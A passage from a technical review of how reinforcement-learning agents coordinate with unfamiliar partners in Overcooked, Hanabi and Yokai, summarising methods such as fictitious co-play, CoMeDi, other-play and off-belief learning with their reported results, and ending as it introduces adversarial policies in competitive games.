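| The partner, visible at once | The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
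| The partner, visible only over time | The partner stands still or acts at random | Take over the partner's jobs |

Each test came in several versions because small changes, such as the position of an onion on a counter, could alter what an agent did. Across four new kitchens, no agent trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-designed planning agent passed 86% of the tests with odd states, 95% of those with visibly odd partners and 75% of those meant to require memory. This agent had almost no memory, so an agent could evidently pass many of the memory tests by playing sensibly, without identifying its partner.

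Knott and colleagues also started some agents' training episodes from states in recorded human games. These agents passed more of the tests with unusual states and more of the tests with unusual partners. Yet their average reward with 20 held-out models of human play stayed the same or fell, depending on the type of human model they had trained with, so average reward alone would not have shown the improvement. In Gessler and colleagues' experiments, a wider range of starting states did raise scores with unfamiliar partners, perhaps because their agents had previously trained only with copies of themselves, whereas Knott and colleagues' agents had already trained with models of people.

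Writing such tests by hand is slow, and agents may fail in ways that nobody thought to test. Gross, Betten and Spieker (November 2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to find bad starting states automatically. It works for agents whose networks estimate the total reward still to come. Agents that share a reward should produce similar estimates, so a state is suspicious if one agent's estimate is, say, 100 and the other's is 20. Comparing the estimates doesn't require playing the game. They tested the method in four cooperative games, none of them Overcooked, and counted a game as a failure if its total reward fell below a threshold set from the same agents' ordinary games. In most of the set-ups tested, the selected states exposed more failures than random or genetic search did.

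The agents in these tests had trained together, so none of the failures involved an unfamiliar partner. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that a low reward could mean either that the agents chose incompatible actions or that one of them played badly. Their method could miss a pure clash of conventions. In the lever game, two strangers would each expect 1 point, so their expectations would match even as they pulled different levers.

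### Varied partners

Fictitious co-play is based on the assumption that self-play agents fail because they have trained with too few kinds of partner. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents by self-play with different seeds and kept three copies of each, from the start of training, the point where it reached half its final reward, and the end. They then trained a new agent with all 96 copies, which no longer learned. Different seeds produce partners with different conventions, and the earlier copies are less skilled.

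In a study where 114 people each played with every type of agent, these agents scored significantly higher than self-play agents and agents trained with a model of human play. People also preferred them. To find out which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues removed the earlier copies and counted the soups delivered in 540 steps with artificial partners.

| Test partner | All 96 copies | Fully trained copies only | Fully trained copies with varied network designs |
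|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Held-out self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The agents in the middle column had practised with partners that had 32 independently formed sets of habits, yet they delivered less than half as many soups with the proxy. Practising with varied habits was therefore not enough. Clumsy partners leave objects in strange places, so the agent sees a wider range of states. They also leave most of the cooking to the agent, so it learns not to wait for help. The experiment does not separate these two benefits.

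A pool of this kind still contains only behaviour that the reward encourages. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so self-play produces only agents that cook onion soup. But a person may dislike onions and use only tomatoes. In that paper, an agent trained by fictitious co-play spoiled such a person's tomato soup.

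### CoMeDi: a human convention or wider observations?

Agents trained with different seeds may still end up with much the same habits. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore searched for incompatible conventions on purpose. Their algorithm, CoMeDi, trains one policy after another. Policy πₙ maximises

J(πₙ, πₙ) − α J(πₙ, π*) + β J_M(πₙ, π*),

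where π* is the earlier policy that πₙ works best with. The first term rewards good self-play and the second penalises good play with π*.

With only these two terms, a policy can learn to sabotage games with other policies. It might put a plate somewhere odd at the start of each game and stop working if its partner doesn't pick the plate up. It would then score badly with other policies even if it cooked the same way they do. The third term, called mixed-play, discourages this. An episode begins with a mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play, then switches without notice to ordinary self-play, where sabotage lowers the policy's score. In a small game on a balance beam, a player stepped off the beam in 16% of cross-play games without mixed-play in training. With a moderate amount, this never happened, but with too much, the new policy copied the first one exactly in 24% of games.

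People play with a separate policy that trains by self-play and also learns to copy the moves each policy in the collection makes in its own games. In Coordination Ring, 25 people played with four agents. The plain self-play agent scored 2.08 on average, the agent trained with a collection built without mixed-play scored 2.48, and the CoMeDi agent scored 3.68. The average with an expert human partner was 3.25.

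Sarkar and colleagues then investigated whether CoMeDi had found a convention that people already use or had covered a wider range of observations. They trained a classifier to assign each observation to one of the eight conventions. For 2,349 of 5,000 observations from games with people, the classifier gave one convention a probability above 50%. In half of those, it was convention 1, which plain self-play had found. Twenty of the 25 people followed convention 1 most often, three followed convention 8 and two followed convention 3, but nobody kept to a single convention throughout.

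Plain self-play matched the most common human convention but had the lowest score, probably because people followed that convention only loosely. Fewer than a quarter of all 5,000 observations clearly fitted convention 1, so an agent that had learned only that convention would often have faced unfamiliar situations.

The effect of mixed-play supports the same reading. Mixed-play accounts for 1.20 of the 1.60 points by which CoMeDi beat plain self-play, and it works much like Gessler and colleagues' wider range of starting states, because policies practise self-play from states that a mismatched pair has created. But it also removes saboteurs from the collection, so the final agent has better examples to copy. Sarkar and colleagues credit both the discovery of several human-like conventions and the sturdier policy. Their results fit the sturdier policy better as an explanation, although all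 the observations come from games with CoMeDi, whose movements influence which way people go. A more direct test would be to train convention 1 alone from mixed states and then pair it with people.

### One partner, many kitchens

In cross-environment training, an agent practises by self-play in constantly changing kitchens. The method is based on the assumption that coordination fails because agents learn habits tied to a single kitchen. In Jha and colleagues' study with human partners, agents trained this way outscored agents trained with a population of partners, and people rated them above every other type. This result seems odd at first, because the agents had practised only with themselves.

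Carroll and colleagues proposed almost the same experiment in 2019 and suggested two reasons it might work. An agent trained in arbitrary kitchens meets far more states, so the states an unfamiliar partner creates are less unfamiliar to it. The agent may also need more general ways of coordinating, which may be the ones people use. Jha and colleagues favour the second explanation, which they describe in terms of general norms. In their small game with two green squares, separate runs could all learn to take the nearer one, which supports this explanation.

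The November 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues makes it possible to check whether the same thing happens in Overcooked. They trained eight agents in varied kitchens and eight in each standard kitchen, and measured how differently the agents in each group acted in the same state:

D = H(average policy) − average of H(each policy),

where H is entropy. D is zero if all eight choose alike. Averaged over the five standard kitchens, D was 0.299 for the agents from varied kitchens and 0.309 for the others. The agents from varied kitchens were more alike in Coordination Ring (0.245 against 0.384) and less alike in Asymmetric Advantages (0.387 against 0.242). Even in the ring, some of them set off clockwise from one corner with an onion and others anticlockwise. The kitchen generator changes each kitchen's orientation, but a clockwise habit remains clockwise when the kitchen is rotated, so rotation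 gives an agent no reason to drop it.

Training in varied kitchens therefore did little to make separate runs agree. Greater competence in unfamiliar states probably explains more of the benefit in Overcooked than agreement between runs does. The evidence is indirect, because D also includes harmless differences, such as taking different routes to the same pot.

Since some conventions survive, Zhang and colleagues varied the partners as well. Their method, CECP, trains a new agent in varied kitchens with 18 partners, which are early, middle and late copies of six agents also trained in varied kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried combining the two kinds of variety, with little success. Zhang and colleagues added a second training task, predicting the next state of the game. That state depends on the partner's actions, so the agent has to keep track of its partner. Without this task, scores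 with unfamiliar partners were clearly lower.

In the human study, 73 people played 200 steps with each of six agents in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, which included fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and cross-environment training alone. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, whereas fictitious co-play and CoMeDi had trained specifically for each one.

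### Blocked states

Kang, Lee and colleagues proposed another source of variety in May 2026, and it requires no new kitchens. They assume that strangers cook sensibly but take different routes and divide the work differently. To imitate such strangers, they penalise a training partner for entering a chosen state:

R′ = R − α if the next state is blocked, and R′ = R otherwise.

In practice, the penalty grows gradually as the partner approaches the blocked state. A partner that must avoid one stretch of corridor has to go round the other way. The method gradually stops blocking essential states, such as picking up a plate, because partners that can't cook are of little use. The main agent spends half its training with copies of itself and half with these partners, and never learns which state is blocked.

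The table shows the average score with an unfamiliar partner trained by the same method.

| Layout | Plain self-play | Fictitious co-play | Varied kitchens | Blocked states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |

The gap in Counter Circuit is again misleading. It was 78 points for blocked states, whose agents scored 246 with their own partners, and only 4 points for fictitious co-play.

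Removing the blocked partners lowered the cross-play score in Counter Circuit from 168 to 38. Another method, whose training partner chose some of its actions at random, also scored 38 there. Random actions also create new states, so that kind of variety was evidently not enough. A partner that consistently takes a detour changes both the states that arise and the habits the agent must adapt to, and the experiment cannot show which change had the larger effect.

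Kang, Lee and colleagues also used a game in which four agents on a small grid must reach four different goals. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the goals, and all are equally good. Agents trained by plain self-play scored 990 with their own partners but 77 with unfamiliar ones. With unfamiliar partners, agents trained by fictitious co-play scored 236, and agents trained with blocked states scored 957. Every agent can see where the others are heading, so an agent that is used to several assignments can take whichever goal is left. As in the ten-round lever game, clashing conventions may barely lower the scores of adaptable agents.

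Forty people then played one-minute games in the five standard kitchens. The agents trained with blocked states scored highest in all five and had the fewest collisions with people per soup delivered.

### Inferring what the partner intends

Most of these methods train one policy to work with everybody. Ni and colleagues (2026) argue that such a policy tends to become a compromise that does reasonably well with most partners but doesn't really adapt to any of them. They illustrate this with a signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob either guesses the number, gaining 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or passes for 0. He then learns the answer. There are 24 one-to-one codes matching numbers to signals, and Bob can't learn in advance which one a stranger uses. If he guesses at random, he loses half a point per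 round on average, but if he remembers earlier rounds, he can work out the code. In the experiment, a single policy trained with many Alices kept up when there were few of them but fell behind as their number grew.

For Overcooked, Ni and colleagues sort the training partners into groups by how well they work together:

s(A, B) = [J(A, B) + J(B, A)] / [J(A, A) + J(B, B)].

For the invented kitchen matrix near the start, s is 340/420 = 0.81 for runs A and B but 60/380 = 0.16 for A and C, so A and B would probably share a group. The method trains one specialist policy for each group. During a game, networks predict the partner's intentions, such as fetching an onion, and the agent switches to the specialist for the group the partner most resembles.

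With unfamiliar partners, this agent matched or beat a single policy in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. In Counter Circuit, both kinds of agent improved as the number of training partners rose from 5 to 75, and the specialists improved more. The unfamiliar partners were trained with randomly altered rewards, which gave them distinct strategies, so the test suited a method that identifies strategies.

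Ni and colleagues counted how often each method chose the action that the partner's original teammate would have chosen. A rival method for selecting specialists did so more often than theirs but scored lower on average. Performance therefore depended on more than reproducing the convention the partner expected, which complicates the case for inference.

An agent can also learn to infer its partner's skill without separate specialists. Zhang and colleagues found that they could predict a partner's level of training from the internal state of a CECP agent, and that these predictions became more accurate as the game went on. They found no such improvement for an agent trained only in varied kitchens. In one Coordination Ring position, the CECP agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled. With a less skilled partner, it preferred to walk to the upper pot and finish the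 soup there, so that at least one soup would be cooking.

Inference can itself be brittle. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, decided against feeding a new partner's moves into a network that classifies strategies, because such networks can misread unfamiliar behaviour, especially from people. Their agent instead predicts the partner's next move under each of K known strategies and updates the weight w of each one:

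w ← (1 − α) w′ + α/K, where w′ is proportional to w · exp(−η × prediction error).

The term α/K keeps some weight on every strategy. Without it, a strategy that has predicted badly for a thousand steps has almost no weight, and the agent is slow to detect a change in its partner. When Li and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without this term failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

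They tested the method with 119 people in a busier version of Overcooked, with two recipes and time limits on orders. It scored significantly higher than both a single policy trained with a population and an agent trained with partners from a generative model. With artificial partners, it beat the single policy in three of four kitchens with each of the three training populations. In the fourth kitchen, a version of Forced Coordination, it lost with all three populations. In its best case there, it scored 57 to the single policy's 79.

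The failure in Forced Coordination is surprising because inferring a partner's style should help more there than in most kitchens. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports that partners' styles fall into distinct groups in the standard Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit kitchens, and are more uniform in the other three. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to unskilled training partners. Neither cook can make a soup alone in Forced Coordination, so an agent that often trains with a poor partner seldom earns a reward and learns the basic job less well.

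## Hanabi and Yokai: new partners in cooperative card games

Hanabi players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees the partner's hand but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5, and the team has to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game each player holds five cards. On each turn a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names one colour or number and points out all the cards in the partner's hand that match it. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and the team regains a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. The team loses one of three shared lives when a player plays a card that does not fit its stack. The team scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25, but usually gets zero if it loses all three lives.

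It can take two hints to describe a card completely, one for its colour and one for its number. A perfect two-player game has room for fewer than 30 hints, and the team has to play 25 cards, so it helps if a hint carries extra meaning. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Off-Belief Learning*. Under the rules of the game, a hint that a card is green shows that the card is green, whoever gives it. If the partners name colours only for cards that fit a stack, the hint also means "play this card", and this extra meaning is a convention.

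### Private codes and other-play

Agents trained by self-play develop conventions that unfamiliar partners can misinterpret. In the study that introduced other-play, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with SAD, then a leading self-play method for Hanabi, using four network designs and three seeds for each. One agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in its hand, but an agent from another run responded to the same hint by playing its second card. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs.

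In Hanabi, other-play shuffles the five colours separately for each player, so a code that depends on a particular colour fails during training. Hu and colleagues tested other-play with and without an extra task, in which the network predicted whether each of its own cards was playable or safe to discard.

| Training method | Own partner | Partner from another run | Partner from another run, weakest agent left out |
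|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Card prediction on its own raised cross-play scores more than other-play did, even without relabelling or new partners. Hu and colleagues think card prediction encourages agents to rely on the literal content of hints.

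Without card prediction, other-play leaves a gap of more than 8 points. Treutlein and colleagues suspect the method itself may be at fault, rather than incomplete training, because several incompatible policies can be equally good under other-play. The scores give this some support. Leaving out the weakest of the 12 agents raises the average from 15.32 to 18.28, so the pairings involving that agent averaged about half a point. One agent trained with other-play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not affect this code, so other-play does not discourage it.

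Under other-play, the smallest networks coordinated almost perfectly, while larger ones settled on a wider range of strategies. Card prediction narrowed the gap to 2 points without removing any ties, perhaps because it steered most runs towards the same literal style of play. None of these scores measures brittleness separately, because a misread hint both wastes lives and leaves the team in an odd position, where a network may play badly because the position is unfamiliar.

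Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams kept their points even if they lost all their lives. With the other-play agent, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. That self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only by seed, so its cross-play score was a poor predictor of its score with people.

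### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning prevents private codes by changing how an agent interprets the past. A player who wants to know their own hand can combine the visible cards with the partner's behaviour:

P(hand | history) ∝ P(hand) × ∏ π(partner's action at step s | hand, history up to s)

Here P(hand) gives probability only to hands that fit the visible cards and the literal content of the hints, and π is the partner's policy. Conventions affect the calculation only through π. Suppose a green card has a 40% chance of being playable, judging by the visible cards. If the partner names green for 90% of playable green cards and 10% of unplayable ones, the hint raises the chance to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 86%. If the partner gives hints at random, the chance stays at 40%.

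The method replaces π with a fixed policy π₀, usually a random one, whatever the partner's real policy is. It then looks for the policy π₁ that chooses the best action under this belief. The value of an action a is

Q(a | history) = Σ B₀(hand | history) × [reward for a + value of continuing with π₁], summed over possible hands,

where B₀ is the belief that π₀ produced all past actions. The agent thus treats the past as random but expects sensible play in the future.

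A game with the same cat-or-dog setting as the Button Game shows why assumptions about a partner's future play matter. Alice sees the pet and can switch on a lamp without losing points, lose 5 points to lift a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can guess the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or end the game for 0.5. Self-play pairs agree on a lamp code, which earns 10 or −10 with a stranger, depending on whether their codes match. An agent that trains with a random partner ends the game for 1 point, because that partner wouldn't use anything it was shown. Off-belief agents lift the barrier and score 5 with both their own partners and strangers.

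Hu and colleagues proved that each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁ once the designer fixes how much randomness to allow in choosing actions. Two laboratories that use the method correctly should therefore reach the same policy, without listing any symmetries or breaking any ties. The proof requires players to take turns. In the lever game, both players choose at once, so there is no past to reinterpret and off-belief learning is identical to self-play.

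In a game as large as Hanabi, nobody can calculate B₀ at every turn during training, so a second network estimates it:

1. Let π₀ play games with itself, and train a belief network to predict a player's hidden hand from what that player has observed.
2. Let π₁, the policy in training, play games with itself.
3. At each turn, draw a made-up hand from the belief network and put it in place of the real one.
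4. From that made-up position, carry out π₁'s action and the partner's reply, and adjust the estimate of Q towards the points gained plus the estimated value of the player's next turn.
5. Once π₁ has finished training, use it as the new π₀ and repeat to obtain the next level.

A level 1 agent uses only literal information. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, so it can infer that a card is probably useful because its partner chose to mention it. Agents at higher levels make further inferences of this kind.

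Hu and colleagues tested four levels with three unfamiliar partners. Rank bot is an other-play agent that names numbers to tell its partner to play a card. Colour bot does the same with colours because it earned a bonus for colour hints early in training. The human proxy learned from recorded games from a website.

| Agent | Own partner | Partner from another run | Rank bot | Colour bot | Human proxy |
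|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

(Rank bot is one of the five other-play agents, which helps to explain their high score with it.)

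Level 1 scores almost 21 points without any conventions, so shared conventions add only about 3 points for these agents. Yet level 1 loses between 7 and 10 points with the three unfamiliar partners. A mismatch between partners evidently lowers the score more than a lack of conventions does, presumably because the partners act on meanings that level 1's hints do not have.

From level 2 to level 4, scores rose by 3 points with colour bot and fell by 1.5 with rank bot. A growing reliance on colour hints would explain both changes. A general improvement or decline in handling unfamiliar situations should have moved both scores in the same direction.

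### A belief network outside its training data

*Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues) points out that off-belief learning applies its belief network, itself a deep network, to games unlike the ones it learned from. The network trains on games that π₀ plays with itself, but then has to guess hands in games that π₁ plays. The difference is greatest at level 1, where π₀ plays randomly and averages close to zero points, while π₁ eventually reaches about 20 in much longer games. In these unfamiliar positions, the belief network may guess a hand that contradicts what both players already know.

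Training the belief network on π₁'s games would not solve the problem. It would then learn which hands tend to go with π₁'s hints, and conventions would return. Off-team belief learning constructs the missing examples instead:

1. Let π₁ play a real game.
2. At each turn, draw a made-up hand from the belief network.
3. In the made-up position, let π₀ take one action, and store the resulting position, together with its hidden hand, as a training example.
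4. Continue the real game with π₁'s action, and repeat from step 2.
5. Train the belief network on the stored examples.

The stored positions resemble those that π₁ reaches, but the hands in them look as they would if π₀ had been playing. Each example depends on the network's prediction from the previous turn, so early errors can carry over to later turns. Cui and colleagues describe the procedure as a rough approximation. In their experiments, they used it for half of the belief network's training games and the ordinary method for the other half.

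They gave teams two lives instead of three to make the shift larger. In a harsher version, they also removed the check that rejects impossible hands, so an impossible card blanked out part of the policy network's input. In this version, the ordinary belief network produced a valid hand at only 83% of time steps while level 1 was training. The figure stayed above 99.5% with off-team belief learning. The table gives the resulting cross-play scores.

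| Level | Check kept: ordinary | Check kept: off-team | Check removed: ordinary | Check removed: off-team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.17 | 21.05 | 16.71 | 21.15 |
| 2 | 22.92 | 23.41 | 21.24 | 23.48 |
| 3 | 23.05 | 23.76 | 22.53 | 23.83 |

The network clearly failed on unfamiliar inputs here, but it failed during training, which made the agents weaker with every partner. At level 1 without the check, ordinary agents scored less than half a point more with their own partners than with unfamiliar ones, so nearly all of the 4.4 points they lost came from poor training rather than a failure to coordinate. The effect on coordination was clearer at level 3, where ordinary agents had a gap of about 1.1 points between self-play and cross-play. Off-team belief learning cut that gap to about 0.1.

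### Practising in a stranger's games

Cui and colleagues also trained the policy itself to handle positions that an unfamiliar partner creates. In off-team off-belief learning, the agent plays one hand and a possible future partner plays the other. At each of the agent's turns, the belief network supplies a hypothetical hand, and training continues from that position as if both players used the agent's own policy. The agent practises in the partner's positions without learning what the partner's hints mean. Gessler and colleagues' wider range of starting states in Overcooked similarly exposed agents to new positions without teaching them a partner's habits, but the Hanabi agents also saw the history that led to each position.

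In the most direct test, Cui and colleagues trained new level-4 agents and took half of the training games from a set of 3,200 recorded games by rank bot or by a human proxy. The table gives average scores ± standard errors.

| Training | Partner from another run | Rank bot | Human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary off-belief learning | 23.66 | 14.47 ± 0.67 | 16.19 ± 0.21 |
| With rank bot's games | 23.59 | 15.66 ± 0.56 | 16.36 ± 0.23 |
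| With the human proxy's games | 23.54 | 14.33 ± 0.63 | 16.64 ± 0.20 |

Retraining on a partner's recordings raised the score with that partner, by 1.19 points for rank bot and 0.45 for the human proxy. Both gains are less than twice their standard error, so their size is uncertain. The retrained agents also caused fewer errors that ended the game by using up the last life, with a drop of 25% with rank bot and 29% with the human proxy.

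The agents scored nearly 24 points among themselves, so the recordings recovered only about 13% of the loss with rank bot and 6% of the loss with the human proxy. Poor state coverage may still explain part of the remaining loss, because 3,200 recorded games can't include every position that a mixed team reaches. Cui and colleagues accept that some shift remains.

Incompatible conventions more likely explain most of the coordination failure with rank bot. Other-play agents scored 22.81 with rank bot in the earlier study, so a partner that shares its conventions can do well. The retrained agents could not learn those conventions because their belief network still treated every hint as if it came from a level-3 agent.

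Before retraining, the partners also caused most of the game-ending errors, 77% in games with rank bot and 89% in games with the human proxy. Training the agent can reduce its partner's errors only indirectly, through the hints it gives and the positions it leaves. With the human proxy, this indirect effect was larger than the direct one, as the proxy's game-ending errors fell by 715 and the agent's own fell by 190. The human proxy is itself a network with limited training data, and it may have been the more brittle player in the team.

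### A sturdier human proxy

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, found that human proxies can be very brittle. They trained imitators on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live and had each one play with copies of itself. The two-player imitators lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player ones in 66% and 76%. Copies of one network share the same conventions, so conflicting conventions cannot explain these losses. Small departures from human play probably compounded, as in Ross and Bagnell's analysis of imitation learning.

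Dizdarević and colleagues repaired the imitators with further self-play. To preserve their human habits, they minimised a combination of two quantities:

(1 − λ) × (reinforcement-learning loss) + λ × (difference from the imitator's choices)

The weight λ controls how closely the finished proxy must follow the original imitator. Practice reduced the share of games that ended with no lives to between 0.04% and 0.34%. The two-player proxies still predicted 63% of human moves in new games, compared with 66% and 71% for the imitators they came from. Practice had therefore removed almost all the failures while preserving most of the human habits, as one would expect if the imitators were brittle.

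The finished proxies serve as test partners in a public challenge, where each entrant plays 1,000 games with them. Dizdarević and colleagues released 1,858 of the two-player games for training and kept the rest private.

| Agent, two-player game | Human games available | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| The proxies themselves | Full collection | 22.76 |
| Agent trained with an imitator | Full collection | 22.59 |
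| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| Agent trained with an imitator | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Imitator | 1,858 | 2.12 |

Paired with the newer human proxies, off-belief learning scored only 1.7 points less than the proxies score with each other. Paired with the older proxy, it had scored about 7 points less than with other off-belief agents. Much of that larger gap may therefore have come from the older proxy's brittleness. The comparison is imperfect because the older proxy was trained on games from a different website, whose players may have had different conventions.

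Fictitious co-play did well with people in Overcooked but lost nearly 9 points here. Its agent had trained with 144 partners from 36 self-play runs, but self-play partners in Hanabi use private codes, and practicing with 36 sets of them does not teach an agent what a human hint means.

### Measuring what a hint conveys

Scores show that two players failed to coordinate, but not which hint one of them misread. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure the extra meaning of hints directly. For every card that a player plays, they calculate the chance of failure from the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. They then define

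convention gap = average literal chance of failure − actual failure rate.

In one of their examples, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. Eight unseen cards match the hints, and three of them are a red 2 or a blue 4, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8. Players who fail much less often than that must be using information beyond the visible cards and the literal meaning of the hints.

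Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap averages zero over many games if the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. The gap was 26.2 percentage points for pairs of people and −0.6 for pairs of simple rule-based programs. For off-belief agents playing with copies of themselves, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. A positive gap does not prove that the players share an agreed code, since a partner who tends to mention playable cards also produces one.

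Games between people and three older AI agents provide good evidence that people can misread a partner's hints. Two of the agents chose hints to prompt a particular action from the human player, and the third, Outer, did not. With all three, people played cards that had an average failure risk of 38% to 41%, based only on the literal content of the hints. With the best agent, 14.4% of these plays failed, compared with 34.4% with Outer. People apparently kept reading intentions into Outer's hints when there were none.

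A month later, Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, broke the gap down by situation. At level 5, about 40% of plays come immediately after a colour hint on the card played. Based on literal information alone, these plays would have a 41.1% chance of failing, but only 0.8% fail. Level 5 has in effect learned that a colour hint means "play this card". This fits the earlier agents' improvement with colour bot and decline with rank bot.

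Fukushima and Puphal then paired agents of different levels. When level 1 gave the colour hints, 13.3% of level 5's plays immediately after them failed. The team scored 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scores with a copy of itself. Unfamiliar inputs probably didn't cause these extra failures, because level 5 plays after a colour hint more often than it does anything else. The failure resembles the collision of the two cooks in the narrow passage, because the hint looked familiar but its meaning had changed. Pairs from levels 2 to 5, which share most of their conventions, averaged between 22.8 and 23.8.

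To measure how much a convention contributes to the score, Fukushima and Puphal prevented level-5 agents from using it. Blocking every play immediately after a colour hint lowered the score from 24.10 to 22.07, and the agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later. Forbidding agents from ever playing a card when they knew only its colour lowered the score by 5.77 points, to well below that of level-1 agents, which use no conventions. The level-5 networks had never learned to play without their main convention, which probably explains some of this loss. Fukushima and Puphal note that retrained agents would lose less.

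People also use the finesse, a hint about one card that signals the partner to play a different card. No off-belief level has learned it. The researchers found 193 cases in which a person played a card that no hint had touched, immediately after a colour hint on another card. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failure, but only 5.7% failed. Level 5 rarely makes such plays. Hanab.live players teach this convention to each other, and it may explain part of the 1.7-point gap between off-belief agents and the human proxies.

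### Describing the game in words

Other-play and off-belief learning both change the training objective. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, kept ordinary self-play and changed the input format. Earlier agents receive a long string of ones and zeros and choose from a fixed list of numbered actions. The new agent, R3D2, receives a written description of the game and of each possible action. Small language models convert these descriptions into numbers, and the rest of the network combines the numbers for the game with those for an action to estimate that action's value.

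In two-player Hanabi, R3D2 scored about as well with agents from other training runs as with its own partner. A self-play agent with the old format did much worse with unfamiliar partners. An intermediate version, which read the text but still chose from a numbered list, scored between the two. When paired with ordinary self-play agents, R3D2 also did better than off-belief agents did. A version trained jointly on two-, three-, four- and five-player games did better still with agents trained by other methods.

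Sudhakar and colleagues explain the result through the symmetries of the game. In the new format, two situations that differ only by colour have almost identical descriptions, so a network is likely to treat them alike. In the old format, each colour has its own inputs, so the network has to learn about each one separately. The encoding of the bulbs in the Button Game mattered for the same reason. Better generalisation would make an agent less brittle and would also discourage codes that depend on one particular colour, so this experiment cannot separate the two causes.

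The test used only three seeds per method. If one run in ten produced an incompatible code, three runs would miss it 73% of the time. R3D2's cross-play scores also fell below its self-play scores as the number of players rose, though they stayed above 15 points.

### Changing the code in Yokai

These comparisons do not show whether agents from different laboratories would coordinate as well as agents from one laboratory's runs. Treutlein and colleagues had proposed that designers should share only general ideas and write their own code. Wolski and colleagues imitated this situation in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players look at face-down cards in private and try to group them by colour. They trained other-play agents with 22 versions of the code, varying the type of network, the number of layers, the starting weights, the learning-rate schedule and several other details. They discarded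 the half of the versions that averaged under 5 points with their own partners.

Among the remaining agents, scores were almost the same with unfamiliar partners from their own version of the code (4.89 points) as with those from another version (4.85). The 95% confidence intervals run from 4.61 to 5.17 and from 4.75 to 4.94, so changing the code might still lower scores by a few tenths of a point, but probably not much more. This is less surprising given D'Amour and colleagues' results with image classifiers, where changing only the seed produced networks that disagreed on half of the unfamiliar images. New code may therefore add little further variation.

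In the earlier Hanabi experiments, by contrast, other-play agents coordinated less well as their networks grew more complicated. Yokai may have fewer incompatible codes for larger networks to find, or the designs tested may have been too similar to reveal them. Wolski and colleagues tested one game and one method, and a single team wrote all 22 versions. They have not yet tried off-belief learning, where each laboratory would also have to train its own belief network.

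## Simulated robots and Go: opponents that seek out bad inputs

In simulated wrestling, penalty shoot-outs and Go, one player's gain is the other's loss. Losing to an unfamiliar opponent is therefore not a failure to cooperate, and these games give no direct evidence about coordination. They show how much one agent's behaviour can disrupt another agent's network. A clash of conventions can't explain a loss, because opponents have nothing to agree on. The main alternative to brittleness as an explanation is that the opponent was better at the game.

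An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one particular agent, its victim. Like an adversarial example for an image classifier, it comes from a deliberate search for errors. However, it can change what the victim observes only by moving its own body or placing its own stones, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can change any pixel.

### Training against a fixed victim

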